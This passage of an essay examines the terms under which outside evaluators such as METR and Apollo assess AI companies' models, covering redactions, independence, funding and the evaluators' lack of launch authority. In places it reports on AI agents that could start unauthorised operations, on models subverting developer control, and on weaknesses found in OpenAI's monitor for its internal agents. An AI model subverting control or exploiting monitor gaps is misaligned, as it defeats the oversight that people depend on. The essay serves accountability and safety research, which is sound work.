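| Apollo at OpenAI | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people, four months, agreed scope | Redactions and delays; OpenAI must confirm some statements by staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run and its records | Redactions and delays |
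| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Agreed scope | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

(Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks.)

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, which may also be true, since the Accord seems to require less than Altman promised.

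An agreed scope limits what an evaluator can discover. METR has technical independence within the training run it is studying, because it can decide what to look for there, but it can't discover problems in other runs. OpenAI chose its largest run for the study, which is harder to dismiss as a hand-picked example than a small one would be. Apollo has a wider scope and will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether hard tests can provoke it, whether it occurred during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

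Apollo's pilot runs until about mid-March 2027. If major models appear roughly every 110 days, OpenAI will probably launch at least one before the pilot ends. Apollo's published reports could then influence only later launches, although OpenAI may hear about problems earlier.

### When staff talk to evaluators

Under the most unusual term in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

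This rule is sensible because an engineer may be wrong about another team's work or may be repeating a rumour. OpenAI would also find it hard to encourage frank conversation if any remark could appear in a public report. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal discourages OpenAI from refusing without a good reason.

But some important facts exist mainly in employees' heads. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team dropped a test because everyone expected a bad result. If no document confirms this, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to it. Management would then learn that someone talked, and in a small team it may not be hard to work out who. An employee who remembers the dismissals at OpenAI in October might prefer to say nothing. Apollo could reduce this risk by asking OpenAI to confirm statements from several teams at once, or by looking for records first.

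OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". This right matters because readers can allow for a gap in the evidence if they know about it.

### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

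On 18 September, before either company had announced its terms, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, who will work under whatever terms become standard. The letter's five conditions are useful for judging the agreements.

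| Condition | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control what they write | METR takes no money from Anthropic but uses its models for free; Anthropic can redact | Independence varies between the four; OpenAI can redact |
| Several organisations bring different skills and views | Other evaluators have less access than METR | Four organisations, each with its own task |
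| Evaluators can be open about methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the board | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo can explain its limits, but some staff statements need attestation |
| The company can't retaliate, and funding survives a harsh report | METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but needs its permission to stay | Apollo normally charges for its work, so it could lose income as well as access |
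| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Roughly met, if "employee-like" covers senior staff | Not met; access depends on the task |

Anthropic does better on access and OpenAI on variety. Neither company is known to have promised evaluators direct contact with its board or protection from retaliatory lawsuits.

Goodfire fits the letter's description of an independent evaluator least well. Its specialists will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the chance of another offer that large would give its owners a strong interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer,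 but it doesn't count as an independent judgement of them.

Under the transparency condition, the signatories want findings and evidence released publicly, subject only to a time-limited redaction process that protects critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. This exception weakens the condition because an AI company's most valuable intellectual property includes its knowledge of how to improve models, and an evaluator who studies the pace of research will base her conclusions on that knowledge. A company could therefore redact most of her evidence while still complying with the signatories' letter.

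The letter's signatories offer the AEF-1 standard as an example of terms the industry could adopt, and cite early uses by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. With a common standard, evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate basic rights with each company, and readers could immediately see where an agreement fell short. A standard wouldn't solve every problem, since METR made some large concessions in the exercise the letter cites.

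Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 proposal for frontier AI audits describes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions. At the first level, auditors have limited access for a limited time, which resembles much of the outside testing that AI companies already commissioned. At higher levels, auditors see more, stay longer and rely less on the company's word. An audit at the fourth level would be strong enough to support an international treaty, because its conclusions would have to be reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

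The OpenAI pilots go deeper than ordinary pre-release tests, but their scopes are fixed and OpenAI can control much of what the evaluators see. They probably belong around the second level. METR's ongoing access at Anthropic could support more confidence over time. Neither arrangement is close to the fourth level, because a few people who depend on the company for access could easily miss a deliberate deception.

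### What METR left out of its Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried a less intrusive arrangement with four companies. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including unedited records of the models' reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The public report concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them very hard to stop.

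The companies had no right to approve the public report. Under some earlier agreements, METR had to submit its reports for approval, so this was real progress. But METR also disclosed several concessions:

- A company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public details. METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
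- METR set a relatively high bar for objecting to a redaction.
- It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither firmly defensible nor very relevant.
- It avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies.

METR attributed these choices partly to its need for good working relationships. It stood by its conclusions and wrote that the pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account.

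A company's ability to withdraw without the public knowing could have the largest effect. Suppose ten companies take part in such exercises, and METR drafts damaging reports about three of them. If two of those three withdraw, readers will see one damaging report among eight companies, or 12.5%, when the true share was 30%. Nothing suggests that a company withdrew from the pilot, but outsiders wouldn't know if one had. METR could make future withdrawals visible by announcing the participants before the work begins.

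The omitted claims are harder to judge. METR's standard sounds reasonable, since any careful evaluator leaves out points she can't defend, but its effect depends on whether METR also applied it to claims that made a company look good. An evaluator who drops doubtful criticism but keeps doubtful praise will produce a report that is too favourable, even if each sentence is true.

Avoiding comparisons also gives the company with the weakest safeguards of the four less reason to improve them, since outsiders can't tell that they are the weakest. But that company may refuse to take part next time if METR publishes a ranking. METR deserves credit for explaining these concessions, because an evaluator that made them without saying so would look more independent.

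### METR's changing view of Anthropic's reports

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work (METR, 2025). METR asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review changed several times as a result. METR found that Anthropic's redactions to the public version were justified on balance and accurately marked.

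Commenting on drafts makes the final report better, but it creates a mild self-review threat because the evaluator later judges an argument she helped improve. One remedy would be to publish her initial objections with the final review, so that readers can see what the company changed.

The next review, in May 2026, was much harsher. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on risks from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the coarseness and framing of its questions, and thought the results gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR didn't soften this criticism to protect its relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic still gave it much deeper access a few months later, which is some evidence that a critical report doesn't automatically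 end an evaluator's access.

In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about the company's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

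Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, and the company had reasons to think the estimate was too high. But most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor well below 2. Only someone who had read the private version could notice the difference, which shows what an embedded evaluator can add.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the new evidence and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR evidently lets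 its staff express their own views, as the open letter recommends.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase, perhaps 80%.

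Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in training methods, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

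Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because if AI progress is dangerously fast, publishing a guide to speeding it up would add to the danger. The redactions also left in the report's main finding, which was uncomfortable for Anthropic.

Readers still have much weaker evidence than METR had. The main public evidence is a trend in benchmark scores, which METR estimates rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. From these numbers alone, a reader could fairly conclude that Anthropic had sped up only a little. Mowshowitz infers in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more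 than would be ideal.

This weakens one of the main arguments for outside assessment. Apollo Research has argued that an independent evaluator can examine a company's secrets and report only the conclusion, which makes the company's claims more credible without revealing anything sensitive. That works for readers who already trust the evaluator, but a conclusion without its evidence gives others little reason to do so. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, made a related point about Anthropic's agreement with METR. She said access needs to come with expertise and tests that others can repeat.

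Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, it did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. The reason isn't public and may have been practical. Still, dropping a check can hide more than redacting a finding, because the evaluator knows what was redacted but doesn't learn what an unfinished check would have found. The public knows about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

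### Letting someone else see the evidence

In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that he accepted there was a case for not publishing the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December because his committee has to scrutinise AI on the public's behalf.

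Anthropic's main objection doesn't apply to Byrne's request, because a reader who keeps the evidence secret doesn't help a rival. Anthropic might reasonably worry that a committee of politicians would leak the evidence. It could instead show the evidence to a second evaluator with the same security obligations as METR. Mowshowitz favours stronger measures in the United States, where Congress could subpoena the company.

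A second opinion would be worth a lot. Suppose a reader is undecided about a claim, and an evaluator with full access gets such questions right 80% of the time. Her report should make the reader 80% confident. If another equally good evaluator examines the question and agrees, and the two don't make the same mistakes, confidence rises to about 94%:

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

The real gain would be smaller, because both evaluators would use data from Anthropic and might repeat any errors in it. But this would be a cheap version of the re-checks in Gujarat, and nobody would have to publish a trade secret.

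### METR's ties to the people it assesses

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The essay appeared in mid-September, before METR's access terms and November findings were public, so later events have tested some of its objections.

Gyges considers METR's personal ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. IESBA calls the risk from such ties a familiarity threat, and it will grow for METR's six staff at Anthropic the longer they share an office with the people they assess.

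METR says its policy is to reduce the conflicts of interest it can and disclose the rest in its reports. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of the team discussed a job at the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. The largest American accounting firms must go further and take an employee off the audit as soon as such talks begin.

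Readers can learn from a disclosure that a tie exists, but not how much it affected the evaluator. Evaluators may not know either, since the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments underestimated their own bias. METR's record is better evidence, and it is fairly good. METR criticised Anthropic's reports twice in 2026, and neither review seems softened by friendship. But readers can't tell from those reviews what METR chose to leave out, and the Frontier Risk Report shows that it has sometimes held back.

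Gyges also objects that METR is too small, with about 35 employees to watch a company of thousands. METR's website lists 27 technical staff. The Anthropic assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will use about two person-years if its team works full time.

Whether that is enough depends on the task. If a fault shows up in 3% of the records of a model's work, an evaluator who reads 100 random records has a 95% chance of finding at least one example, regardless of how many employees the company has. If the fault shows up in one record in 10,000, the chance is only 1%. A small team can therefore detect common problems if it chooses the sample itself, but it will probably miss a rare one unless it has good automatic tools or someone in the company tells it where to look. It also can't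 verify every promise a company makes, a task closer to the one Amodei described.

The final objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR's own disclosures suggest that this may be the most important of the problems, though Gyges treats it as the least important. METR reported that the need for working relationships affected how it designed the pilot and which redactions it contested, but it didn't report softening a claim out of friendship. Bot Mutiny notes a similar disclosure in the November assessment, that criticising redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.

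A longer contract would help protect evaluators. If Anthropic promised METR two years of access, and an outside arbitrator decided whether Anthropic had good cause to end that access early, METR could publish a harsh report in the third month without risking the remaining 21 months. A legal right of access would protect evaluators even better.

### Who should pay the evaluators?

METR and Apollo take opposite approaches to funding from AI companies. METR accepts no money from them and is funded mostly by donations. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. But the companies do give it free use of their models, and it uses a significant number of free tokens, the units of text by which the companies normally charge.

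Gyges points out that the free tokens METR receives from AI companies are worth money, possibly millions of dollars, so METR isn't fully independent even though it refuses cash. METR needs to use the models to assess them, so some free access is hard to object to. Free tokens for its general research and engineering are more of a problem, because a company could withdraw them after a bad report and hurt unrelated work. METR could publish the value of the tokens it receives from each company and buy the ones it uses for other work.

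Donations can also link an evaluator to an AI company's investors. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a programme at the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that these donors expected the money to reach METR but admits there is no proof. METR's ban on donations covers company employees but may not stop money that came from an outside investor. However, the link is indirect, and METR has many other donors, including the UK government's AI Security Institute.

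Donors can also push an evaluator in the other direction, since people who fund an organisation that studies loss of control over AI may well expect alarming findings. In this case, the findings seem to have differed from what the staff expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of METR had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Apollo Research generally charges its clients a fair market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) presents this as the way to build a profession like those in established industries, at least until something better is available. Apollo doesn't accept payment that depends on the result, or separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't take part in evaluating it.

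These rules address crude bribery but do not address the financial value of next year's contract, which DeAngelo identified as the main threat to an auditor's independence. Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose, in 2026. It also offers software for monitoring AI agents. If a company it assesses became a large customer for that software, Apollo would be close to the situation that American law now forbids for auditors.

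| Source of money | Who could punish a harsh report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the company | The company, by not renewing | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| Donations and free model access | Donors, or the company by withdrawing access | Money may run short, and donors have views of their own |
| A common pool that companies must pay into | Whoever runs the pool | Companies may try to influence the people who run it |
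| Taxes | The government | Politicians may interfere, and public salaries may not attract experts |

Donations probably can't pay for embedded evaluation across the industry. If each evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including salary and support, and six companies each need ten, the total is $30 million a year, and a $10 million grant would last four months. Each company's share would be $5 million a year, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing.

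A compulsory pool looks like the best arrangement, because the money comes from those who create the risk and no single company decides who receives it. The experiment in Gujarat gives this some support. The pool's administrators could choose evaluators for their skills and guarantee their funding for several years, which would meet the open letter's demand that funding continue after an unflattering report. Until such a pool exists, a company could pay several years of fees in advance. Apollo would then keep the money even if a harsh report damaged its relationship with the company.

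### Findings without stop authority

As far as anyone outside the companies knows, none of these agreements gives an evaluator the authority to stop a launch. METR can publish a warning about an Anthropic model, subject to redactions, but Anthropic can launch the model anyway. OpenAI can likewise launch a model after a warning from Apollo. An outside evaluator therefore has less power than a listed company's auditor, whose signature the law requires.

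METR's broader assessments aren't designed to decide launches either. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed the companies as a whole, and it intended to repeat the exercise periodically instead of before each release. Periodic assessment suits risks from internal use, which don't begin on a launch date. But a company could release a new model months after one assessment and before the next.

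Publication can still have an effect. Anthropic has told Byrne's committee that it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and considers them serious, and it would now find it hard to tell the public that its research had barely sped up. Evaluators can also get faults fixed. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, although Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

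Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on companies' decisions. A veto for an outside group would be hard to get and would raise the question of who chose that group to decide for everyone. Companies could more easily agree to hold a launch until the embedded evaluators had sent the board a statement about the final checkpoint and the board had answered any serious objection in writing. Evaluators who hadn't had time to finish could say so in the statement, and the directors would have to decide whether to launch without the full results.
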